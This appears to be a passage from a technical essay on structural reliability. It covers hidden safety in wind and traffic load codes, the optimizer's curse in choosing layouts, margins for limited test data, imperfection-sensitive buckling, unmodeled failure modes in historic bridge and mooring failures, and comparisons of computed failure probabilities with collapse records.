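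Their test of regularity is weaker than it looks because all four measures used the mix of sections in the finished design, so an irregular building appears regular if the engineer repeats one section. The drop above 0.8 is better evidence for defensive design, since rationalization alone wouldn't produce a threshold there. An engineer in the earlier survey described the opposite change, in which the loads were reduced too late for a redesign. Both explanations are probably true for some beams.

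Better software could remove some of this reserve. In the study by Dunant and colleagues, beams in buildings designed with a computer model of the whole frame had an average ratio of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the others. However, the buildings with such models were all educational and designed in 2012 or later, while most of the others were commercial, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

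Even a beam with a utilization ratio of 1 can have reserve if the engineer assumed too large a load, because the ratio is calculated from the assumed load and the beam's capacity. Drewniok, Campbell and Orr studied buildings designed for floor loads up to twice those in the Eurocodes.

### Hidden safety in wind loads

Hidden safety is extra strength that comes from conservative standard models rather than from explicit safety factors. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, studied what happens when engineers replace these models with more accurate ones and leave the safety factors unchanged. The more accurate models reduce uncertainty, which makes structures safer, but they also remove the hidden safety.

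Under the Eurocode, engineers calculate wind load by multiplying four values. The wind velocity pressure comes from a map of wind zones. The exposure coefficient accounts for the terrain and the structure's height, and the force coefficient accounts for its shape. The structural factor accounts for gusts not striking the whole surface at once and for the swaying they cause.

Teichgräber and colleagues estimated how far each code value is from the value an engineer with perfect knowledge of the site and structure would use. They compared the code values' accuracy with that of site measurements and wind tunnel tests, which they assumed to be right on average. Scatter here means the standard deviation divided by the mean.

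| Part of the wind load | Correct value relative to code value, on average | Scatter with code model | Scatter with better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind velocity pressure | 0.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.8 | 15% | 5% |
| Force coefficient | 0.9 | 20% | 15% |
| Structural factor | 1.0 | 15% | 10% |

Multiplying the averages shows that the correct wind load is, on average, 0.58 times the code's. They then designed a range of idealized members in steel, concrete, timber and masonry, with different shares of wind and permanent load. For each design they calculated the resistance the member needs, called the design value, and an annual failure probability. They compared the average design values and failure probabilities with those of designs that used the standard models.

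| Model replaced | Average design value | Average failure probability | Added factor needed to restore safety | Average design value with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind velocity pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 times | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.84 | 3.05 times | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Force coefficient | 0.92 | 1.50 times | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 times | 0.97 | 0.97 |
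| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 times | 1.20 | 0.70 |

With all four better models, the average member needed only 62% of its former resistance, but its failure probability rose from about 3 to about 13 in 100,000 per year. An engineer using these models would have better information and follow every rule in the code, but would still design a less safe structure.

The effect differs between the four models because some were more uncertain than others. The wind map is conservative but also inaccurate for individual sites, so local measurements remove enough uncertainty to make up for nearly all the lost reserve. The exposure coefficient is just as conservative but already more accurate, so a better model removes the same reserve and makes up for less of it. The code's structural factor has no hidden reserve on average, so greater accuracy makes the designs safer.

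An added factor of 1.20 on the wind load brings the average failure probability back to its original value. The average design value is then 0.70, still well below that of the standard method. Less resistance can provide the same average safety because designs based on the better models are stronger at sites where the code underestimates the wind and weaker at sites where it overestimates it.

The reduction to 0.70 would save 30% of the material in a rod in tension, but it would make a rectangular beam only about 16% shallower, because the beam's bending resistance grows with the square of its depth. Other loads or limits on movement may prevent the reduction.

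The factor of 1.20 depends on the estimated accuracy of the models, which Teichgräber and colleagues consider the hardest part of the method. They checked the wind map against records from 265 German weather stations. The average ratio was 0.82, close to the assumed 0.8, but the scatter was 36% instead of 30%. They found no data on the accuracy of better models for the structural factor. Other errors matter less because they affect both sets of designs. For example, underestimating how much steel strength varies makes the old and new designs look safer by similar amounts.

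An explicit reliability target doesn't prevent the loss of hidden safety if it was calculated with a different model from the one used for design. In the earlier example of two committees, one assumed a standard deviation of 30 kN for the load and calculated a beta of 3.0 for the accepted rod. Suppose that committee makes 3.0 the target, and an engineer later finds from better measurements that the standard deviation is only 20 kN. Designing to 3.0 with the new figure reduces the mean resistance from 210 kN to 181 kN. The rod's failure probability rises from 7 to 135 in 100,000, although the new load model is correct and the design meets the target. To keep the accepted level of safety, the committee would have to recalculate the target with the new model.

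### Checking an old bridge and designing a new one

Better models reduce safety much less when engineers use them only to check existing structures. Teichgräber and Straub (2022), in *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures*, simulated 10,000 hypothetical bridges under traffic. They estimated that the correct traffic load is on average 0.7 times the Eurocode's value. When they used a more accurate traffic model to design new bridges, the average annual failure probability rose about sixfold, from 4.9 to 31 in 100 million.

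They then increased the traffic load by 30% on the bridges designed with the Eurocode's model. The average failure probability rose to 1.1 in 100,000. According to the more accurate model, 69% of these bridges were strong enough for the heavier traffic. Those bridges had an average failure probability of 1.7 in 100 million, lower than that of the original bridges under the original traffic.

The same model produced such different results because checking an existing bridge doesn't change it. A bridge passes if it is at least as strong as the new model requires, and most that pass are stronger. In a new design, the engineer removes that excess strength, so any underestimate of the load directly weakens the bridge.

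Teichgräber and Straub caution that the absolute probabilities are unrealistically low because their analysis leaves out several uncertainties, including errors in the models of structural behavior. The comparison is more trustworthy than the individual figures, but its result depends on how conservative the standard model was and how much traffic has grown, both of which vary between bridges.

### Choosing the cheapest of ten layouts

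An optimizer can also make a structure less safe even when its reliability estimates are right on average. Suppose an engineer compares ten roof layouts that would all cost the same at the same true reliability. The engineer trims each one until its estimated beta is 3.8. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. For the steel rod, an error of 0.3 would result from assuming a standard deviation of 20 kN for the load when the correct value is about 23.5 kN.

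A layout gets too little steel if the engineer overestimates its reliability and too much if the engineer underestimates it. The cheapest of the ten is therefore the one with the largest overestimate. The largest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which here is 0.46. The cheapest layout therefore has an expected true beta of 3.8 − 0.46, or about 3.34, which means a failure probability of 42 in 100,000, about six times the intended 7.

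The problem grows as the engineer compares more layouts.

| Layouts compared | Expected true beta of the cheapest | Failure probability at that beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 14 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 3.34 | 42 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 115 in 100,000 |

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It comes from choosing the layout that looks best, so it occurs even with an unbiased model and a careful engineer. Even a single layout is less safe on average than the table suggests, because overestimating beta by a given amount raises the failure probability more than underestimating it by that amount lowers it. With an error of 0.3 in beta and no selection, the average failure probability is about 14 in 100,000.

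Real layouts usually have genuine differences in cost, which weaken the effect. If one layout is truly 20% cheaper than the rest, it will probably be chosen whatever the errors are. Errors that all the layouts share, such as a wrong snow load for the site, also don't influence the choice. They make every layout equally unsafe, so comparing more layouts does no further harm.

Byun and colleagues used enough random samples to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 5%, or about 0.015 in beta. An error of 0.3 in beta would have to come from the assumed distributions or the structural model, so drawing more samples from the same model wouldn't reduce it.

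The engineer can correct for selection by re-estimating the chosen layout's reliability with new data or a separately developed model. The new estimate has its own error, but it is no longer biased toward the layout that won. For the rod, raising beta from 3.34 to 3.8 takes about 9% more steel. If the correction makes another layout cheaper and the engineer switches to it, that layout needs a new check too.

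### Designing from limited test data

Small samples of test data are a common source of such errors. An engineer who tests a few pieces of steel can only estimate the mean and standard deviation of its strength. The simplest method, which del Rosario and colleagues call the plug-in approach, is to treat both estimates as exact and run the optimization.

They tested it on their cantilever beam by repeating the whole process 40 times, each time with new simulated test data for stiffness and strength. With 100 tests, the plug-in designs had an average failure probability of 0.131% for stress, just inside the limit of 0.135%. But the standard deviation between designs was 0.043 percentage points, so roughly half would have exceeded the limit. A company that built many such beams would meet the target on average, but about half the owners would get a beam that didn't.

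Aircraft designers usually use a basis value, a low strength that they can be confident nearly all the material exceeds. For the cantilever, this made the beam about 7% heavier than the plug-in design and lowered its failure probability for stress to about 0.002%. In a separate example, a tube in tension, del Rosario and colleagues found that basis values could also leave a design too weak. The basis values were too cautious for a permitted failure probability of 1 in 100, but when the limit was 1 in 10 million, the tubes' failure probability exceeded it by several orders of magnitude, even with a safety factor of 1.5 on the load.

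del Rosario and colleagues therefore proposed a margin that depends on how much data the engineer has. In the version they favor, the engineer designs for a reliability somewhat higher than the required one. The size of the increase depends on how far the estimated reliability might be from the true one. In the ideal case, 95% of designs then meet the original requirement. As the number of tests grows, the margin shrinks toward zero.

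| Method | Cross-section, 100 tests | Failure probability for stress, 100 tests | Cross-section, 1,000 tests | Failure probability for stress, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 9.53 in² | 0.131% | 9.51 in² | 0.135% |
| Basis value | 10.17 in² | 0.002% | 10.05 in² | 0.005% |
| Margin based on data | 9.93 in² | 0.014% | 9.58 in² | 0.094% |

Compared with the plug-in approach, the new margin required 4% more material with 100 tests and less than 1% more with 1,000. With 100 tests, the margin was more conservative than intended because the method approximates the effect of the missing data.

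With very few tests, the method may require an estimated reliability above 100%, which no design can provide. For the tube with a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10 million, this happened in some cases with fewer than 50 tests. del Rosario and colleagues consider this an advantage because it warns the engineer that the data can't support the target. The plug-in approach would produce a design without any warning.

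The new margin covers only errors from small samples and assumes that the engineer has chosen the right type of distribution. Del Rosario and colleagues say it could never replace a safety factor, which also has to cover dangers that nobody has identified. The margin also does not correct for choosing the cheapest of several layouts. An engineer who used it for each of ten layouts could no longer be 95% confident in the cheapest one if the errors differed between them.

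### What the unused strength is worth

Moynihan and Allwood wrote that the surplus steel in the buildings they studied "does not enhance safety". They counted a beam as safe if it satisfied the code, so by their measure a beam with a utilization of 0.5 was no safer than one with a utilization of 1. But the extra strength can matter a great deal if the load model is wrong.

The table illustrates this with the steel rod designed for a beta of 3.8, which has a utilization of 1, and two stronger rods. It shows what happens to each if the standard deviation of the load turns out to be 30 kN instead of 20 kN.

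| Utilization | Mean resistance | Beta, standard deviation 20 kN | Beta, standard deviation 30 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 210 kN | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 263 kN | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 421 kN | 6.9 | 6.2 |

The fully used rod falls well below its target. The rod at 0.8, the level British engineers seem reluctant to exceed, still meets it. A rod with twice the required strength keeps a beta above 6, but this mainly means that this particular error wouldn't make it fail. If it did fail, the cause would probably be something the calculation leaves out.

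Utilization ratios can also understate the reserve against collapse. A floor beam may have a ratio of 0.9 because of deflection while using only half its strength. If the engineer underestimated the load, the floor would sag or shake too much long before the beam broke. An engineer who found a cheaper way to stop the vibration could make the beam lighter but would lose this reserve.

But average utilization is a poor guide to the safety of a whole building, because the unused strength may not be where it is needed. In the earlier example of a roof that hangs from ten rods and falls if any one breaks, the failure probability was 72 in 100,000 with all ten at their limit. If nine of the rods were twice as strong as necessary and one stayed at its limit, the average utilization would be 0.55 and the failure probability would fall to 7 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the rod at its limit. If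 all ten rods instead had a utilization of 0.55, each would have a beta of about 6.5, and the roof would need slightly less steel. In the surveyed buildings, much of the unused capacity was in light beams near the edges, where it does little to help the heavily loaded beams in the middle.

Most beams in code-designed buildings have strength that the code didn't require, so the good safety record of these buildings doesn't show how safe buildings would be if an optimizer trimmed every beam to the limit. The surveys can't show this either, because they measured utilization in designs and didn't follow the buildings afterward.

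Following buildings until enough of them failed would take too long. According to the rod calculation, 100,000 fully used rods would have about seven failures in fifty years, and the same number at a utilization of 0.8 would probably have none. Investigators could learn more from structures that have already collapsed. They could calculate the utilization of the member that failed first and compare it with that of similar members that survived the same storm or snowfall. In Moynihan and Allwood's survey, 18% of beams had a utilization above 0.8. If unused strength gave no protection, about four of every twenty first failures in such buildings should come from that group. If it protected beams as well as it protects the rod, nearly all twenty should.

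For this comparison, investigators would need the original calculations, the sections actually installed, and an estimate of the load at collapse. They would also have to record whether strength or stiffness determined each member's size, and whether a gross error contributed to the failure. A collapse caused by a missing bolt shows little about the value of a thicker beam. If most collapses had such causes, trimming beams to the limit would reduce real safety less than the rod calculation suggests.

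## Failure modes missing from the model

A loose bolt can bring down a beam whose computed failure probability is very low, because the calculation usually contains no loose bolts. When a structure can fail in a way that the calculation leaves out, its true failure probability is roughly a sum:

total failure probability ≈ modeled part + unmodeled part

An RBDO optimizer lets the probability of modeled failures rise to the allowed limit and treats the probability of unmodeled failures as zero. If the unmodeled failures don't depend on the dimensions the optimizer changes, their probability stays the same, and the optimized structure is no more exposed to them than any other. But if removing material also makes them more likely, optimization increases the risk that the model leaves out.

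### Buckling modes that coincide

Engineers know amplification best from buckling. A thin-walled box column can bow sideways as a whole (overall buckling), or its walls can ripple (local buckling). For a given weight, a wider box with thinner walls resists overall buckling better and local buckling worse. The strongest perfect column of that weight therefore has the proportions at which both happen at the same load, because with any other proportions the designer could delay whichever came first by changing the width.

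Engineers long used coincident buckling loads as a design rule. Stroud's *Optimization of Composite Structures* describes how they sized stiffened panels by fixing some proportions from experience, then setting the overall and local buckling loads equal to the applied load. Computer programs that minimize weight often produce coincident buckling loads without the rule.

In 1962 Koiter and Skaloud suggested that such designs might be especially sensitive to imperfections, meaning small deviations from the intended shape. Van der Neut confirmed this in 1969 with an idealized column, in which two flat flanges carry the load and webs hold them apart. Bushnell (1981) explains how this column behaves in *Buckling of Shells*.

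1. At the local buckling load the flanges ripple. They can still take more load, but their stiffness against further compression is only 41% of what it was.
2. The load at which the whole column bows depends on the stiffness of the flanges.
3. If the two buckling loads are equal, the column needs its full stiffness to stay straight just when the flanges lose more than half of theirs. It collapses suddenly.

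Van der Neut gave a more exact account in a letter to Bushnell. Only one flange loses stiffness as the column starts to bow, so the bending stiffness falls to 58% of its original value. Columns between 76% and 100% of the length at which the local and overall buckling loads coincide are then unstable as soon as local buckling begins.

Real flanges are never perfectly flat. Their slight waves grow as the load increases, so they lose stiffness gradually, and the column bows before it reaches the theoretical load for either flange buckling or buckling of the whole column. The loss of strength is greatest where those two loads coincide. A flat plate or a simple column is usually stable after it buckles, so the sudden collapse comes from the interaction between the two modes. A calculation that checks each mode separately on a perfect column omits this interaction.

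### How much strength a small imperfection costs

Koiter had worked out a general theory of such losses in 1945. For many structures that collapse suddenly when they buckle, it gives

greatest load = buckling load of the perfect structure × (1 − S × imperfection^(2/3))

S measures how sensitive the structure is to imperfections. Because of the exponent, even tiny imperfections cause a large loss. Building the structure eight times as accurately reduces the loss only to a quarter of what it was.

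Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, derived the two-thirds law for a simple column fixed at its base. At what they call the naive optimum, the column is just strong enough to resist both buckling and crushing. For a column 20 times as long as it is wide, their equilibrium equation gives a 5% loss of strength if the column leans by 1 in 10,000, and a 20% loss if it leans by 1 in 1,000. The two-thirds law overestimates the second loss at 24% because it is accurate only for small imperfections. A column 10 times as long as it is wide loses about 14% at the larger lean. These figures leave out the material's loss of bending strength under compression, which would weaken the columns further.

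A truss can have many more coincident modes than a column. Peek and Triantafyllidis's *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* analyzes trusses in which every compressed member buckles at the same load. The loss of strength again followed the two-thirds law when members were slightly bent or joined off-center. Small errors in member lengths or joint positions mattered less. The paper also cites a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at about 40% of the theoretical load of a perfect dome, and notes that a compressed cylinder can lose four-fifths of its strength or more. Cylinders can be this sensitive without any optimization, so a large loss doesn't by itself show that an optimizer made the structure worse.

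### Optimized panels and shells

Stroud, who worked at NASA, minimized the weight of two stiffened panels, one aluminum and one graphite-epoxy (a carbon-fiber composite). Both were 0.76 m long and had to carry 525 kN per meter of width. The resulting composite panel had three buckling modes exactly at the design load. The aluminum panel had four, with several others less than 1% above it. Stroud then gave the panels a bow of 0.3% of their length, about 2.3 mm, which could lower the buckling load by 45%.

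In another example, Stroud designed a composite panel for a temperature 111 K below the material's curing temperature and optimized the angle of the fibers in the skin. The resulting design had fibers at 66 degrees and a skin only 0.1 mm thick, which carried none of the compression at the design temperature. When the panel was 18 K warmer, its buckling load fell to 20% of the design load. Temperature had little effect on a similar panel with the fibers fixed at 45 degrees. Optimizing the angle saved weight by relying on a temperature that the design problem treated as certain. Stroud points out that a panel may carry more load after its skin has buckled, so its strength need not fall as far as its buckling load.

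Bushnell's 1981 survey contains a similar result for a cylinder with internal rings, under external pressure like a submarine hull. An optimizer minimized the cylinder's weight while requiring that it not buckle below 12.55 MPa. The optimizer used simple formulas that treat the skin and each part of the rings as if they buckled separately, and four buckling modes were at the limit in the final design. A more accurate analysis, in which the rings could bend together with the skin, predicted buckling at 11.35 MPa, about 10% below the required pressure even for a perfect shell. A 15% reserve in every mode would have covered an error of that size.

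Stroud and Bushnell optimized these structures without probabilities. An RBDO optimizer with the same mechanical model would also remove weight until several modes were close to their limits. A low target failure probability would not correct for an interaction missing from g.

### When the model includes the imperfections

A design with coincident buckling loads loses the most strength to imperfections, but it starts out stronger than others of the same weight, so it can end up about as strong. Bushnell reports that Crawford and Hedgepeth calculated optimum lattice columns and sandwich panels with wavy members and found no great penalty for making the buckling loads coincide. Their results suggest that overestimating the design's strength is more dangerous than using the shape the optimizer chooses, so the designer still has to add a margin for the imperfections. Other work in the survey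 partly supports their finding, because some stiffened panels were very sensitive to small imperfections but relatively less sensitive to larger ones.

Including the imperfections in the model changes the optimum. Thompson and Lewis gave van der Neut's column wavy flanges and searched again for the strongest design of a given weight. With small waves, the best column would bow at a load slightly below the one that would ripple its flanges. With larger waves, the optimum moved back.

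*Optimization of an Axially Compressed Ring and Stringer Stiffened Cylindrical Shell* (Bushnell, 2007) made the same comparison for an aluminum cylinder 1.9 m long, with stiffeners running along and around it. The weights are for half the cylinder.

| Shape the optimizer assumed | Weight |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 31.8 lb |
| Imperfect, with four versions of the analysis | 39.4 to 41.9 lb |
| Perfect, but with twice the load and twice the allowable stress | 46.8 lb |

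In the perfect case, the optimizer reduced the overall buckling load to about the design load. In the lightest of the imperfect cases, the overall buckling load was about 1.9 times the design load. An imperfect shell bends as soon as it carries any load, and the bending grows rapidly as the load approaches the overall buckling load. If the overall buckling load had been close to the design load, the bending would have overstressed the skin and stiffeners. The optimizer kept a large reserve against overall buckling because the model now included this bending.

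The reserve required 24% to 32% more metal than the perfect shell, while covering the imperfection with a factor of 2 on the load required 47% more. The factor of 2 might also cover other errors, but not all of them. Analysis with a more detailed program showed that the 46.8 lb shell would collapse near its ends at 97% of the load Bushnell had designed it for, a kind of collapse the optimization program could not predict.

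Reliability-based optimization can also account for imperfections. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures* (1989) added random shape deviations to a column on an elastic foundation and optimized the design with a reliability-based method. The deviations significantly changed the optimal design. Engineers can correct for a known effect this way, but not for failure modes that nobody has thought of.

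### Flutter at Tacoma Narrows

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 65 km/h. Leon Moisseiff designed it using deflection theory, without an optimization program or failure probabilities. The theory accounts for how the weight and tension of the cables keep a long suspension bridge in shape, and it implies that a long bridge needs little deck stiffness. Moisseiff treated the wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge was strong enough to resist.

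On the day of the collapse, the deck began to twist back and forth. In flutter, the twisting changes the force of the air on the deck in a way that amplifies the motion, so the deck takes energy from the wind with each cycle until something breaks. A deck's shape and its stiffness against twisting help it resist flutter. Using stronger steel in the same girders would not have made the deck stiffer.

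Cost clearly influenced the design. State engineers had planned stiffening trusses 7.6 m deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Moisseiff proposed solid girders 2.4 m deep, which brought the estimate down to about $8 million. The New York Review of Books lists the bridge among those that engineers designed for cars alone, so its deck did not have to be stiff enough for heavy trains. The deep trusses looked wasteful because the calculation left out flutter, but they would have given the deck much of the stiffness it lacked. This is an example of amplification, although a human designer made the reductions.

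### Chain bending at the Girassol buoy

In 2002, mooring chains began to break on a buoy that loads tankers at the Girassol oil field off Angola. Elaine Maslin's report on mooring failures lists three of the buoy's nine lines as parted, plus two more. According to *Chain Out of Plane Bending (OPB) Fatigue Joint Industry Project (JIP)*, engineers had designed the chains using a conventional fatigue assessment that followed American Petroleum Institute recommendations.

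When a chain moves, its links normally turn against each other without bending much. At Girassol, the chains were under high tension. Strength tests had also deformed the links where they touched, so they fitted together closely. As the chains moved, the links bent instead of turning freely, and repeated bending cracked them. *Numerical Analysis of Contact Stresses Between Mooring Chain Links and Potential Consequences* notes that the standards had not previously covered this kind of bending.

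Neither account attributes the failure to pressure to economize. The project attributes it to the combination of high tension and large chain movements in the first deepwater buoy of this type. Under these new conditions, bending that had been relatively harmless in earlier moorings caused the failure. The case therefore shows that a failure mode was omitted, and gives no evidence that anyone had removed a useful reserve.

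The owner would have had no warning from a computed failure probability either, if it covered only what the standards covered. For example, the probabilities that Stanisic and colleagues calculated for chains in two seas concern overload in storms. Safety factors on fatigue life have a similar limitation. ABS Consulting's *Study on Mooring System Integrity Management for Floating Structures* (2015) explains that they cover uncertainty in load and resistance, so they protect against a stress missing from the assessment only by accident. ABS Consulting considers inspection most valuable for finding damage from unexpected mechanisms, such as chain bending, but reports that underwater inspection is poor at finding fatigue cracks in chains.

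A joint project on the problem started in 2007 and involved 26 companies. They tested full-size chains and produced the industry's first curves relating this kind of bending to fatigue life, so designers can now account for it.

### Bridge types extended beyond experience

Paul Sibly studied failures of this sort in his 1977 doctoral thesis. According to American Scientist, he focused mainly on failures that occur when engineers extend existing procedures to new situations. He and his advisor, Alastair Walker, published the results the same year. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse Kind Of* lists their main examples as the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in 1970. In each case, an effect that designers could neglect in earlier bridges became decisive in a bridge that was longer, lighter or otherwise different.

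The Dee Bridge in England carried trains on iron girders. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* gives its span as 29 m, which was long for the time, and its safety factor as 1.5, which was low. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, had built many shorter bridges of the same type, according to the engineer and historian Henry Petroski. In May 1847 workers covered the wooden deck with 125 mm of ballast, partly to protect it from sparks. The first train to cross afterwards fell into the river, and five people died. Most likely, tie rods pulling off-center on the girder compressed its top flange until it buckled sideways like a column. Doubling the length of a simple column reduces the load at which it buckles to a quarter. Stephenson blamed a derailment, but eyewitnesses contradicted him.

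The table lists the other bridges, with the Millennium footbridge in London as a later example.

| Bridge | Effect that earlier designers could neglect | Pressure for economy |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 1879 | Wind on tall, light iron piers | Likely: the designer was known for cheap bridges |
| Quebec, 1907 | Buckling of very large compressed members, under more weight than the engineers had assumed | Likely: the bridge company was short of money |
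| West Gate and Milford Haven, 1970 | Buckling of thin steel plates during construction | Partly: box girders use little steel |
| Millennium, 2000 | Sideways force of people's footsteps | Little sign of it: the designers wanted a slender appearance |

Engineers did not use RBDO to design any of these bridges, and all but the Millennium Bridge predate codes calibrated to a reliability target. The Millennium Bridge didn't fall, but it closed for about 20 months while engineers added dampers. An article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) includes the bridge in the pattern because it revealed a failure mode that nobody had acknowledged.

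The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters* attributes the pattern to economy, with engineers making a working design lighter, cheaper and more elegant until it fails. This fits Tacoma Narrows well but the Dee less well, because the danger there came from the longer span and added ballast as well as from the low safety factor that saved iron. Firth recalls in *Learning from history* that steel box girders were still fairly new in 1970 and had spread quickly during the 1960s, so inexperience may have mattered as much as thrift. Sibly's description covers any extension to a new situation, whether or not it saves money.

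The failures occurred roughly 30 years apart. Discover attributes this to new generations of engineers who ignore old lessons, while Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, raises the possibility of coincidence. Five selected collapses can't show which explanation is right. Better calculation evidently didn't prevent failures. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, observes that some of the most significant bridge failures happened during the great advances in analysis between the 1840s and the 1930s. But engineers also built far more large bridges in those years, and a list of collapses doesn't show how many equally daring bridges stayed up.

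### The rod and its connection

The steel rod from the earlier sections has a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 over fifty years at a mean resistance of 210 kN. Suppose its connection to the roof can also fail, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the calculation omits this. The true failure probability is then about 107 in 100,000, or 15 times the target, which corresponds to a beta of 3.07 instead of 3.8.

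If the connection fails because a welder sometimes leaves out a weld, changing the size of the rod does not change how likely that failure is. The same is true of the gross design error considered earlier.

The connection might instead be too weak because the engineer overlooked some bending in it. If its strength varies as much as the rod's and its size is always in proportion to the rod's, a connection failure probability of 1 in 1,000 means a mean resistance of 184 kN when the rod has 210 kN. A thicker rod then comes with a stronger connection. The table gives the total failure probability in both cases, per 100,000 over fifty years. Each total is the sum of the rod's and the connection's failure probabilities, which is slightly too high when one heavy load could cause both failures.

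| Mean resistance of the rod | Missing weld, unrelated to rod size | Weak connection, in proportion to rod size |
|---|---|---|
| 263 kN (utilization 0.8) | 100 | 1 |
| 231 kN | 101 | 17 |
| 210 kN (exactly at the target) | 107 | 107 |

Reducing the rod's strength from 263 to 210 kN raises the total failure probability by 7% if the missing failure mode is a missing weld, but makes failure about a hundred times as likely if it is a weak connection. The computed failure probability is the same in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to tell which one applies. The optimized rods are equally unsafe, but the unused strength that the optimizer removed had given much more protection against the weak connection than against the missing weld.

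Van der Neut's column can be a worse case than the weak connection. Trimming a rod only removes reserve strength, while an optimizer that makes two buckling loads coincide also chooses the proportions at which imperfections weaken the column most.

### Evidence that could separate amplification from omission

Comparing failure rates in service would take a very large sample. Suppose ordinary structures fail from unmodeled causes with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over fifty years, and optimization doubles that to 2 in 1,000. Investigators would have to follow about 23,000 structures of each kind for fifty years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. RBDO has produced too few structures for such a study now.

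Historians could add surviving bridges to the list of famous ones. They could record the depth, width and span of each 1930s suspension bridge's deck, and how far it moved in the wind. If flutter was merely omitted from the design models, shallow and deep decks should have moved about equally. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which opened in 1939 with shallow girders like those at Tacoma, also moved in the wind until engineers stiffened it. That suggests amplification, but a proper comparison would need every large bridge of the period.

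Laboratory tests can compare designs more directly. Thompson, Tulk and Walker made stiffened panels from epoxy plastic and froze small waves into them by heating, loading and cooling them. According to Bushnell's survey, imperfections reduced strength most in the panels whose local and overall buckling loads coincided. This is good evidence of amplification for one known mechanism, but the experimenters chose an imperfection already identified in theory as dangerous.

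In a fairer test, the designers would not know which effect the testers will add. One team would design one set of structures with an RBDO program and another by ordinary code rules, all with the same computed failure probability. A second team would then choose effects missing from the model, such as a bow, a warmer day or a flexible connection, and apply them to both sets. An equal rise in failure probability would indicate omission, while a larger rise in the optimized set would indicate amplification caused by the shapes the optimizer chose, since both sets had the same computed reliability. To measure the effect of lost reserve, the team could add a third set of code designs with the surplus strength that surveys find in real buildings. Much of this needs only computing time, because detailed programs already contain failure modes that the simpler models used in optimization leave out,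 such as the collapse near the ends of Bushnell's cylinder.

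## Whether computed failure probabilities match observed failures

Since the 1970s many engineers have believed that real structures fail far more often than reliability calculations predict, because the calculations leave out human error. Recent counts of collapses suggest that most kinds of structure fail less often than predicted, but there is evidence for both views. The moorings of mobile drilling units clearly failed more often than intended, at several hundred times their target rate.

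### Failures blamed on human error

In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a study of 800 failures from insurance companies' files. They concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of these failures, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014). In *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987), Ellingwood attributed most failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use, rather than to random variation in loads and materials. He had led the work on the American load factors of 1980, and he acknowledged that codes of this kind still did not account for errors.

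*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviewed 216 publications and reported that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. It cites Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

These percentages divide failures by cause, so they don't give a failure rate on their own. Suppose a calculation is exactly right about overload and weak material, and a share s of all failures has other causes. Then

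actual failure rate = computed failure rate / (1 − s)

If causes left out of the calculation account for 60% of failures, the actual failure rate is 2.5 times the computed one, and if they account for 90%, it is ten times. The older view assumes that the calculation is right about the causes it includes, which the collapse counts give reason to doubt.

The share of incidents attributed mainly to design also depends on who keeps the record. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch databases and found that the main cause lay in the design phase in 15% of 401 incidents from a construction newspaper, 26% of 151 arbitration cases and 61% of 189 confidential reports. Most of the confidential reports came from building-control officers and structural engineers, who often see a mistake before it is built. 84% of the confidential reports involved no damage.

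Even a well-investigated failure can be classified in more than one way. In 2003 five balconies fell from a new block of flats in Maastricht, killing two people. The builders had made the lowest balcony slab thinner to save money, which left a concrete ridge under a column without proper support from the foundation wall. After cracks appeared, they put a steel support under the ridge, but its bolted connection was inadequate. The ridge broke, bringing down all five balconies. Investigators might classify this as either a design error or a construction error. A court convicted the engineer of record for inadequate checking. Ren and colleagues complain that investigations in construction mostly stop once they have found a human error, without asking what made it likely.

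### Proske's comparison for buildings

The engineer Dirk Proske has compared computed failure probabilities with collapse records for several kinds of structure. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) divide the number of building collapses in a year by the number of buildings standing. A collapse usually means that a chain of member failures has destroyed the building beyond repair, though another definition they mention also includes partial collapses. Their worldwide figure, from an earlier survey of many publications, is 3.3 collapses per million buildings per year, excluding those caused by earthquakes and floods.

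The computed failure probabilities come from 21 publications. Four deal with structural analysis in general, four with earthquakes, four with wind, three with foundations, three with human error, two with fire and one with snow. Their results differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The highest is 21% per year for existing concrete structures which, taken literally, means that nine in ten such structures would fail within ten years.

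Excluding accidental actions such as earthquakes, the median computed probability is 10.6 per million per year, or 3.2 times the observed collapse frequency. Proske and Schmid therefore judge the calculations conservative on average.

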